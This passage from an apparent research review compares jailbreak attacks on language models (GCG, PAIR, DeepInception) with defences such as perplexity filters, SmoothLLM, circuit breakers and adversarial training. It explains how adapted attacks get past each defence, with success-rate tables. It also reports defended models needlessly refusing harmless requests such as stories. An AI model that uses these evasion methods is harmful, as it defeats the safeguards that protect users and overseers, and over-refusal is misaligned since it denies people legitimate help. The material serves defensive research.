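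The attacks differ more in how they get an answer started.

| Weakness | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model seldom stops a harmful answer | Shown by prefilling and deeper training | Shown by activity during answers | Likely, from the DAN persona |
| The request no longer registers as harmful | No, because the suffix comes after it | Shown in two models | Unlikely, from similar role-play |
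| The refusal signal fades just before the answer | Shown in small open models | Not found in the one study that looked | Likely, from similar role-play |
| Gibberish overrides the request | Shown | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

GCG and role-play thus seem to interfere at the same point, the markers before the answer, though by different means. PAIR instead changes the request before the model reads it. Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the leading closed models may fail in other ways.

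## Perplexity filters, random perturbation and safety reminders

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it controls what reaches the model. If the detective-novel publisher rents the model behind its assistant, it can reject a reader's message, change it or add instructions to it. Researchers proposed all three kinds of defence in 2023. Perplexity filters reject messages that look like gibberish, SmoothLLM randomly changes some of a message's characters, and safety reminders instruct the model to answer responsibly.

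Early tests suggested that a filter stops almost all GCG attacks but does little against PAIR. Those tests did not adapt the attacks to the filter, and a 2025 study that did got a different result.

### Rejecting improbable text

A perplexity filter scores each message with a language model and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. In 2023, Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed a filter that scores the message as a whole. Jain and colleagues tested this approach and a windowed version, which divides the message into stretches of ten tokens and rejects it if any stretch scores too high.

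Scoring perplexity in windows helps because readable text can lower the average for a message that contains a short piece of gibberish. Suppose a user sends 100 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. Perplexity is a geometric average over tokens, so the whole message scores only about 56, while a window inside the suffix scores about 10,000.

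Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified AdvBench request, so that the filter would pass them all. They then made GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on five open models. Without a filter, the attack's success rate ranged from 4% on ChatGLM to 96% on Guanaco. The windowed filter caught every attack, and the plain filter missed 1% of them on one model.

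Both filters also rejected harmless messages. On everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, the plain filter rejected 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed filter's rate varied from about 2% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop one in ten ordinary messages. They suggest sending flagged messages to another defence instead, such as a second model that paraphrases them, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that a second model adds computation and may itself need defending.

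Jain and colleagues also tried an early adaptive attack. They changed GCG's loss so that the search would prefer suffixes with low perplexity:

loss = (1 − α) × loss for the target phrase + α × loss for perplexity

With α at 0.1, almost every suffix passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Larger values of α made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the success rate before filtering from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues still concluded that the filter held up, at least against the search methods available in 2023.

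### Voting over damaged copies

GCG finds a suffix by searching over exact tokens, and small changes tend to break it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured this in *SmoothLLM* by changing characters in suffixes that had succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama-2. Some kinds of change reduced success to below 1% when applied to 10% of a suffix's characters. The paper's four researchers also worked on PAIR.

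SmoothLLM makes use of this brittleness in four steps:

1. The program makes several copies of the message, often ten.
2. In each copy, it changes a fixed share of the characters at random. It can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous patch or insert extra characters.
3. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the program returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

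The program changes characters throughout the message, because it has no way to tell where a suffix begins or whether there is one.

The average attacked prompt for Llama-2 had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, typically about nine of them in the suffix. If the suffix stops working once eight of its characters have changed, about 20% of the copies will still jailbreak the model, according to Robey and colleagues' formula. With ten copies, an attack passes the majority vote only if at least six succeed. The next table shows how often that happens.

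| Chance that one altered copy still works | Chance that at least 6 of 10 copies work |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 97% |

The vote almost eliminates attacks that rely on a brittle suffix, but it can make an attack with a readable prompt more likely to succeed than it would be on a single altered copy. For example, a request for the detective-novel assistant to brief a translator on the last chapter still makes sense with some wrong letters. If 80% of its altered copies still work, the attack succeeds in 97% of votes.

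Robey and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that a suffix always works if fewer than a certain number of its characters are changed and always fails otherwise. Real suffixes may not have such a sharp limit, since the effect can depend on which characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic version. The original guarantee covers only suffixes, so it doesn't apply to PAIR or DeepInception.

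SmoothLLM's main drawback is that the model answers a damaged version of every message, including harmless ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9% when SmoothLLM used 20 copies and changed a patch covering 5% of the characters. Replacing scattered characters lowered accuracy more, to 64.3% for Llama-2 with the same number of copies. Robey and colleagues consider the loss manageable when SmoothLLM changes up to 5% of the characters.

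Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids the loss by answering the original message whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As written, this rule would let attacks through. When the perturbation breaks a brittle suffix, the vote finds no jailbreak, so the program would send the intact suffix to the model and return the answer. The description probably contains a mistake, because they report that the variant resists attacks about as well as the standard version.

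Ten copies also require ten answers. The delay is small (4.2 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, compared with 3.7 for two copies), but the provider pays for all the computation. Two copies already give much of the protection, because the attack then succeeds only if both answers are jailbroken. With 10% of the characters replaced, two copies reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2.

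The judge can also distort the results. With 20% of the characters changed, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counts this reply as a jailbreak, so changing more characters sometimes appeared to make the defence worse.

### Static tests of GCG and PAIR

Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter against prompts that GCG and PAIR had produced for undefended models. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters changed in each copy. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain JailbreakBench request. The table shows attack success rates. The GCG results for the two GPT models come from suffixes made on Vicuna.

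| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR, no defence | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |

On Vicuna, the perplexity filter removed almost all of GCG's successes but only seven of PAIR's 88. Chao and colleagues conclude that PAIR is much harder to defend against. But the filter also stopped two thirds of PAIR's successes on GPT-3.5, and they don't explain why. PAIR writes different prompts for each target, so the ones that worked on GPT-3.5 may have been less like ordinary text.

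SmoothLLM more than halved PAIR's success on Vicuna, although PAIR's prompts are readable. Changing one character in ten puts an error in about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9^5). PAIR also stops at the first prompt its judge accepts, which may have barely worked. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the protection against PAIR as moderate and the loss of normal performance as unfavourable. It proposes changes that preserve a message's meaning instead.

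This protection also came from changing twice as many characters as Robey and colleagues consider manageable. Their own paper reports a larger effect on GPT-3.5, with PAIR's success falling by a factor of 29 rather than five. But for some of their results, they tried several settings and reported the best one, which makes a defence look stronger than it would with settings chosen in advance.

An attacker can adapt PAIR to SmoothLLM without redesigning it, by running the usual search against the defended service and counting prompts that fail the vote as refusals. Chao and colleagues didn't test this. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG. SmoothLLM's random changes prevent an attacker from computing a gradient through it, so Robey and colleagues optimized suffixes against an approximation that smooths over tokens, then transferred them to SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better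 than ordinary GCG suffixes, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the approximation may have been poor.

### Reminders and examples of refusal

Two further defences only add text to the prompt. The self-reminder, proposed by Yueqi Xie and colleagues in 2023, is an instruction to answer responsibly. The in-context defence, proposed by Zeming Wei and colleagues the same year, adds an example conversation in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Both need very little extra computation.

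Li and colleagues tested them against DeepInception. Their scores are average ratings in which 20% means that the model gave no harmful answers.

| Target model | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 69.6% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.2% | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.8% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
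| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 20.8% | 20.0% |

Li and colleagues say that the self-reminder generally fails to protect models, but in their results it worked very well on three of the six. It halved GPT-4's score, which removed more than nine tenths of the harm measured above the scale's 20% minimum.

The result for GPT-3.5 is uncertain. On the paper's first scale, its score rose slightly with both defences, which would mean they made its answers a little more harmful. On the second scale, which starts at 0%, the self-reminder lowered its score from 23.2% to 0.8%, so the two scales can't both be a good guide to how well the defence works on this model. The results for Vicuna are more consistent, as the self-reminder made little difference on either scale.

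On Vicuna, the self-reminder worked much better against GCG than against the readable attacks. GCG's score fell from 86.0% to 46.0%, PAIR's from 49.2% to 40.4% and DeepInception's from 71.2% to 66.0%. GCG's search fits a suffix to one exact prompt, so any added text could disrupt it, and the model may not have followed the reminder any more closely than under the other attacks. An attacker who knew the reminder's wording could include it in the search.

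The in-context defence also made Llama-2 refuse harmless requests. In examples from Li and colleagues, it declined to write a science-fiction story, mentioning the crime from the defence's own example as if the user had asked about it. It also refused the DeepInception template with a harmless goal and answered a greeting with a warning about illegal acts. Without the defence, Llama-2 handled all these requests normally.

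These are single examples, so they don't show how often the problem occurs, but they raise the possibility that some of the low scores in the table come from models refusing stories in general. To find out, researchers would have to send the same defended models ordinary story requests and count the refusals.

### Attacks adapted to a word-pair filter

Boreiko and colleagues, whose perplexity limit appeared in the section on threat models, used it to test what happens when the attacker knows about the filter. It needs no neural network, because its probabilities are ratios of counts from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text:

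p(b after a) = number of times a is followed by b / number of times a appears

They add one to every count so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity threshold for each eight-token stretch is 38,276, which 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

This is very lenient. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would assign every text a perplexity of 32,000, so a stretch of text can pass even if its token pairs are, on average, less likely than a uniform random guess. Ordinary GCG suffixes still fail, because they contain many pairs that almost never occur.

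Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to the filter. For GCG, they restricted the shortlist at each step to replacements that would pass. For PAIR, the attacker model wrote a new prompt whenever the filter rejected one. They made a similar change to PRS, which combines a handmade template with a suffix. It changes the suffix at random and keeps changes that lower the loss, so it doesn't need gradients. The next table shows average success rates on ten open models.

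| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |

(The paper gives GCG's average for the original attack as 9%, but the figures for the ten models average 0.9%.)

The static test reproduced the earlier finding that the filter stops GCG but not PAIR. After adaptation, GCG recovered most of its success and overtook PAIR again. GCG's original search did not penalise rare token pairs, so the filter could block the suffixes it found, but the models were still vulnerable to suffixes without such pairs. PAIR's prompts already passed the filter, so adapting PAIR did not improve its results.

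The adapted suffixes were still far from normal prose. For PRS on Llama-2-7B, the median score under the filter fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold.

The static ranking thus measured how often attacks made without a filter happened to pass one. A defender who relied on it would expect the filter to stop 97% of GCG's successes, but an attacker who knew about the filter would lose only about 16%. The loss was larger on some models, such as Llama-2-7B, where GCG's success rate fell from 36% to 24%.

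This study gives stronger evidence that the filter is weak than that GCG beats PAIR. PAIR was behind even without the filter, partly because of the test conditions discussed earlier. On Vicuna-13B, the adapted GCG kept 60 of every 70 successes. If it had kept the same share in Chao and colleagues' test, it would have scored about 48% with the filter instead of 3%, still well behind PAIR's 81%. The adapted attacks therefore lower the estimate of how much a filter helps against GCG, but they don't settle which attack is stronger overall.

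### Why the earlier adaptive attack failed

Jain and colleagues had also adapted GCG to get past a perplexity filter, but with much less success. One difference is that they added perplexity to the loss, so the search kept optimizing for lower perplexity even after the suffix could pass. Boreiko and colleagues only required the suffix to stay below the filter's threshold, so the search could otherwise optimize for the target phrase alone.

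The earlier filter was also much stricter, rejecting about one in ten ordinary messages. When Boreiko and colleagues made their own filter stricter, lowering the share of ordinary text that passes from 99.9% to 95%, the success rate of PRS on Llama-2-7B fell from about 62% to around 25%. The two studies therefore disagree partly about how many harmless messages a service can acceptably reject.

They also disagree about whether making an attack require more computation counts as security. Jain and colleagues argue that it does, because real attackers have limited budgets. Boreiko and colleagues tested this by comparing their word-pair filter with filters that use Llama-2's own perplexity. PRS succeeded on 62% of requests against every filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the model-based ones. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of security, because the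 search took longer but the model was no more robust.

For this attack, Boreiko and colleagues have the better argument. The median search took about seven times as much computation against the model-based filter as with no filter, an increase that is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. A much larger increase could still deter people with small budgets.

The attacker may not need a copy of the protected model either. Boreiko and colleagues found that adapted suffixes made on Llama-2-7B transferred to several versions of GPT. However, the attacker in these experiments knew the filter's exact counts and threshold. If a provider kept the threshold secret, an attacker would have to estimate it by sending test messages.

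None of these filter studies tested DeepInception, but a perplexity filter would probably pass its template, as it passes most of PAIR's prompts.

### The cost to ordinary users

A filter that accepts 99.9% of ordinary text may still reject many long messages, because every stretch of a message has to pass. Boreiko and colleagues confirmed the 99.9% figure on a separate set of instructions, but these averaged only 30 tokens. A document with 1,000 separate eight-token stretches, each with an independent 0.1% chance of rejection, would be rejected 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). Real rejections probably cluster in unusual documents, which would lower this figure, but a whole pasted chapter is still clearly more likely to be rejected than a short question.

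How often the filter rejects a request also depends on the language. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 HarmBench requests and counted how many the filter rejected. These requests are harmful, but the filter scores only how common the token pairs are, so the results also suggest how often it would reject harmless messages.

| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |
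| Russian | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |

Boreiko and colleagues describe the filter's rejection rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word forms, although it rejected more than a quarter of the messages in Spanish, German and French. They built the filter from a collection that is officially English-only. Complex word forms can't fully explain the high rates, because Russian has them too and the filter rejected only 1% of the Russian messages. The way the tokeniser splits each language probably also matters.

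A provider could reduce these errors by collecting counts from text in every language its users write. It could also use the filter only to decide which messages need a closer check, as Jain and colleagues suggest, so that a false alarm would add a little computation instead of denying the user an answer. Either change would make the filter less disruptive for users, but an adapted GCG suffix that passes the filter would still reach the model.

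## Training models to resist, tested with attackers who adapt

A developer that owns a model's weights can also change the model itself. Researchers have tried training models on attacks, disrupting the internal activity behind harmful answers (a method called circuit breakers), teaching models to refuse partway through an answer, and teaching them to reason about a safety policy before they answer. The first two methods did well in their developers' own tests, especially against GCG. Later researchers designed attacks specifically against circuit breakers and broke the defense completely.

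### Training against GCG

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and rewards it for resisting. GCG makes this expensive, because a single suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on an A100 processor by the estimate of Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving them little by little. Each of the 500 training updates works as follows:

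1. The program draws eight prompts from the pool.
2. It runs five GCG steps on each, against the model as it currently stands.
3. It adjusts the model to resist the improved prompts.

After every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Eight full GCG searches at every update would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

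The third step uses two losses:

away loss = −log(1 − p(target phrase | attack prompt))

toward loss = −log p(refusal | attack prompt)

The away loss is 2.3 when the model gives GCG's target phrase a 90% probability and about 0.01 when it gives the phrase a 1% probability. The toward loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

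Mazeika and colleagues compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no adversarial training. HarmBench includes 200 plain requests and 100 that refer to an accompanying passage of text. The table shows attack success rates on both kinds of request.

| Attack | Zephyr, plain | R2D2, plain | Zephyr, with passage | R2D2, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 1.0% | 86.0% | 48.0% |
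| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 21.0% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| Handmade jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% | 88.7% | 36.2% |

R2D2 stopped GCG on plain requests but prevented less than a fifth of PAIR's successes. Mazeika and colleagues note that the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG and suggest training on several kinds of attack. They didn't test DeepInception, but the most similar attacks they tested, the handmade jailbreaks, lost most of their success on plain requests.

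R2D2 answered 48% of the requests with a passage when there was no attack but only 21% with a GCG suffix, so the suffix made it more likely to refuse. The model had probably learned in part to refuse anything that looks like a GCG prompt. An attacker would leave the suffix out, so the 21% understates the risk for these requests.

### Disrupting the states behind harmful answers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe a defence meant to work without knowledge of the attack. (Zou and two of the others had also worked on GCG.) They argue that although many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, the internal activity that produces the answer doesn't depend on which attack was used. Their method trains the model so that this activity no longer leads to a coherent harmful answer.

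The training uses a set of harmful texts x and a set of ordinary conversations y. Let h_old and h_new be the activity of the original and retrained models at chosen layers. The loss is

a × max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))) + b × |h_old(y) − h_new(y)|

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes activity on harmful text away from its old direction until it is at right angles to it. The second term keeps activity on ordinary conversations close to what it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term (b is 0) and ends with equal weight on both.

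A model that refuses well rarely produces the states that this training needs to change. Many of the training examples therefore omit the harmful request and contain only the harmful answer. Training took 20 minutes on one A100.

If the detective-novel assistant had circuit breakers for spoilers, a GCG suffix might still make it begin "Sure, here is the culprit's name", but the rest of the answer would become incoherent. The same should happen after a PAIR prompt or a nested story if the model's internal activity as it answers resembles its activity on the training examples, which is less certain when a crime is told as fiction.

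The next table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and results from a test for needless refusals on 500 harmless requests from real conversations with GPT-4.

| Test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
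| Handmade jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it was trained against, and circuit breakers did better against every other attack. The gap was largest for prefilling. R2D2's training changes only how an answer opens, so it helps much less once the attacker has supplied the opening.

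PAIR was the most successful of these attacks against both models with circuit breakers, possibly because it rewrites the request, which can change the answer's content and move it further from the training examples. Zou and colleagues found that protection against one category of harm depended largely on how similar the training categories were to it.

Needless refusals rose moderately. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers raised the number of harmless requests refused from 11 to 31 out of 500. The increase on Mistral-7B, from 10 to 17, could be due to chance. R2D2 refused 53, and Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, refused 103.

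Circuit breakers lowered Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, only from 7.60 to 7.53. R2D2 scored 6.0, but it is unclear how large a drop that was, because Mazeika and colleagues give the same Mistral model a score of 6.5 rather than 7.60. R2D2 also had different fine-tuning data, so the adversarial training may not account for the whole drop.

These tests ran the attacks against the defended models without redesigning the attacks to defeat circuit breakers. One month after the circuit breakers paper appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with an attack that directly adjusts the numbers representing each token. Schwinn made only a few simple changes to a similar attack, for which Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B.

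A chat service accepts only text, so its users can't run this attack. Zou and colleagues call the threat model unrealistically strong, and Schwinn agrees that the result may not apply to ordinary jailbreaks. But the result shows that the model could still produce harmful answers, which matters to a developer that publishes the model's weights.

### Refusing late and reasoning first

Deeper refusal training has a similar aim to circuit breakers but trains the model on ordinary examples of interrupted answers. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it nearly stopped prefilling attacks and cut GCG's success by about half or more. In principle it should also help against PAIR and role-play, because Chua and colleagues found that the signs of harm are strong once the model begins to answer, but the GCG and prefilling results don't show how large that benefit would be. A model that has learned to stop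 at any point might also break off harmless answers, such as a violent scene for a crime novel, so a fair test would need to count those too.

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, acts before the answer begins. It trains a reasoning model to consider a written safety policy while it thinks about the request. Each attack should then face a different obstacle:

- **GCG:** The suffix has to influence a stretch of reasoning as well as the first words of the answer.
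- **PAIR:** The model can ask what a persuasive prompt is really requesting.
- **DeepInception:** The model can notice that the characters in a story are working out something the policy forbids.

The reasoning can still go wrong. If a model decides that a request is acceptable because it is fiction, the policy offers no protection.

### Thirteen attacks on models from 2023 to 2025

The survey by Xu and colleagues, published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, includes o1-mini, a model trained with deliberative alignment. It covers 13 attacks, ten models and 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, with Llama Guard as a check, and people decided when the two disagreed.

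The survey didn't run GCG or DeepInception, so the closest attacks it did run, LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM, serve as substitutes. LLM-Adaptive, like GCG, uses output probabilities to search for a prompt that makes the model open with a word such as "Sure". ReNeLLM, like DeepInception, nests the request inside a scenario. The table also includes ActorBreaker, which leads up to the request over several messages.

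| Target model | LLM-Adaptive | PAIR | ReNeLLM | ActorBreaker | Average of 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.0% | 67.5% | 83.0% | 70.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 37.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 54.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 54.5% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 14.0% | 79.5% | 35.5% | 23.2% |
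| o1-mini | 0.0% | 16.5% | 68.5% | 53.0% | 16.8% |

GPTFuzzer, which mutates ready-made templates, shows a contrast between models similar to that seen with LLM-Adaptive. It succeeded on 92.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9.0% to o1-mini and 1.0% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues conclude that recent models with reasoning-based safety training are far more robust. They report an average success rate of about 17% for both o1-mini and Claude, although their table gives 23.2% for Claude.

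DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are recent and very large, but they were slightly easier to jailbreak on average than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mazeika and colleagues had similarly found no link between size and robustness within six model families. They did find large differences between families, which they attribute to training.

It is harder to say which part of the training helped. Xu and colleagues credit reasoning about safety, extensive testing by outside attackers and several layers of protection, but they didn't test these separately. Their summary of training methods lists deliberative alignment for o1-mini but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did about as well against PAIR. Both models also have guardrails. The survey doesn't measure how often either model refuses harmless requests.

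The near-zero results for LLM-Adaptive need particular caution. The attack succeeded on at least 91% of requests to every open model in the survey, but on at most 5% of requests to each of four newer closed models. It relies on output probabilities, so some of the difference could come from closed services giving an attacker less feedback.

Xu and colleagues also worried that newer models might have seen HarmBench during training, so they wrote new requests that overlap little with it. Nearly all the rates on this new set are multiples of 2%, which suggests it has about 50 requests. The next table compares the two sets.

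| Attack | o1-mini, HarmBench | o1-mini, new requests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HarmBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| PAIR | 16.5% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 32.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 68.5% | 48.0% | 79.5% | 36.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 76.0% | 35.5% | 50.0% |

Newer models kept most of their average advantage over older ones on the new requests, and Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that exposure to HarmBench doesn't explain all of that advantage. But PAIR's success rate more than doubled on both models, while ReNeLLM's fell. The choice of requests matters a great deal, even for the most robust models. On Qwen2.5-Max, LLM-Adaptive's success rate rose from 0% on HarmBench to 74% on the new requests.

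The researchers also fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench. GPTFuzzer then succeeded on at most 10% of requests, old or new, but PAIR still succeeded on 44% to 52% and ReNeLLM on 62% to 84%. Simple safety training thus worked well against variations on known templates, as it had against DeepInception in Ma and colleagues' test, but much less well against prompts that another model writes from scratch.

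### Five defences in the same survey

Xu and colleagues also added five defences, one at a time, to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Besides circuit breakers and the self-reminder, they tested Aligner, in which a second model rewrites the answer, and two detectors, Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard. The table shows the share of each attack's successes that each defence removed, with Mistral first and Llama second.

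| Defence | LLM-Adaptive | PAIR | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 16% / 96% | 15% / 78% | 37% / 79% |
| Circuit breakers | 90% / 90% | 47% / 76% | 69% / 61% |
| Aligner | 98% / 99% | 12% / 15% | 32% / 58% |
| Llama Guard | 99% / 100% | 25% / 0% | 59% / 27% |
| Hidden State Guard | 100% / 100% | 96% / 97% | 99% / 100% |

Circuit breakers again defended better against an attack that searches for an agreeable opening than against PAIR. PAIR still succeeded about 43% of the time against circuit breakers on Mistral-7B, well above the 23.3% that Zou and colleagues measured. The two groups used different judges and may also have run PAIR with different settings.

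Circuit breakers were weakest against some attacks that spread the request across several turns or disguise it. They removed only 24% of ActorBreaker's successes on Llama-3-8B, leaving a success rate of about 51%. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims about circuit breakers to single-turn conversations.

These attacks could respond to the defended model's answers, but Xu and colleagues kept each attack's original settings and didn't redesign it around the defence. Hidden State Guard's near-perfect scores therefore measure its performance against an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

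### Twelve defences against attackers who knew them

Nasr and colleagues tested what happens when attackers do know the defence. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. They chose and adjusted a method for each defence, using gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model mutates earlier attempts, and human attackers.

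| Kind of defence | Defences | Result of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success on all three |
| Training | Circuit breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, 95% success |

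Of the 12 broken defences, only RPO and circuit breakers are designed to stop jailbreaks. The other ten try to stop prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. The 12 results are therefore strong evidence about how researchers test defences, but only two are directly relevant to GCG, PAIR and DeepInception.

The attack on circuit breakers looks a lot like PAIR, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each request instead of 30 streams of three. There are several important differences:

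- Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights between sessions, so it gets better at attacking this particular defence.
- The attacker model has no safety training and receives the methodology section of the defence's paper.
- The score it receives for each attempt is graded. It combines a safety classifier's rating with how likely the target model finds a chosen harmful text, whereas PAIR's judge only returns 1 or 0.

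With these changes, the attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The prompts are text that anyone could type, so the main objection to Schwinn's result doesn't apply here. But searching for the prompts requires output probabilities, which many users of a closed service can't obtain.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They consider gradient attacks unreliable, so they used one only against RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning (96% versus 98%).

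Human attackers did best. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, they collectively broke every challenge in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. The contest covered only prompt injection. A challenge counted as broken if any one participant succeeded, so these figures don't show how an average person would do.

The researchers say trained defences failed because they were trained on a fixed set of known attacks. That explanation doesn't fit circuit breakers well, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers and avoided relying on attack prompts. The attacker model's prompts may instead have drawn out harmful content while keeping the defended model's internal activity unlike the training examples. The researchers didn't examine that activity, so this is a guess.

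Nasr and colleagues make an exception for training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model, as R2D2 does. They expect it to give real robustness, but only against the kind of attack used in training. R2D2's results are consistent with this. On plain requests, GCG succeeded 0% of the time and PAIR 57.5%. OpenAI more recently extended the idea to attacks in ordinary language by using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, but the range of attacks covered still depends on what the attacker model can find.

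### Whether a higher cost counts as protection

A defender could reply that no real attacker has unlimited resources, so a defence that makes jailbreaks harder is useful even if a research team can break it. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument when breaking the defence would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, but not when a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

Their standard is the right one for a paper that claims a defence is robust. The reply has more force for a running service, which can also limit attempts. Suppose a defence lowers the chance that one attempt succeeds from 20% to 1%, and each failed attempt carries a 2% risk of losing the account. The defence then lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account from 93% to 34%. An attacker with a downloaded model has no account to lose, so the same defence only raises the average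 number of attempts needed from about five to about 100.

Much also depends on whether the attacker has to start over for every request. Reinforcement learning produces an attacker model that could reduce the effort needed for later requests, much as a universal GCG suffix does. Nasr and colleagues don't report how well their attacker models work on new requests or how the success rate grows with the attack budget. Without those figures, we can't tell how much effort circuit breakers add to a jailbreak.

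The reply is weakest for attacks that already use few tokens. On Llama-3-8B, Xu and colleagues measured an average of about 444,000 tokens per request for LLM-Adaptive, 74,000 for PAIR and 5,700 for ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM was also the most successful of the three against o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on both HarmBench and the new requests. Making a long search use more tokens would do little to stop someone who can get an answer with a few nested scenarios.

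## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A company that runs a chat service can add a separate classifier, or guard model, to check requests and replies. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model replies. An output classifier reads the reply, and some classifiers read the request and reply together.

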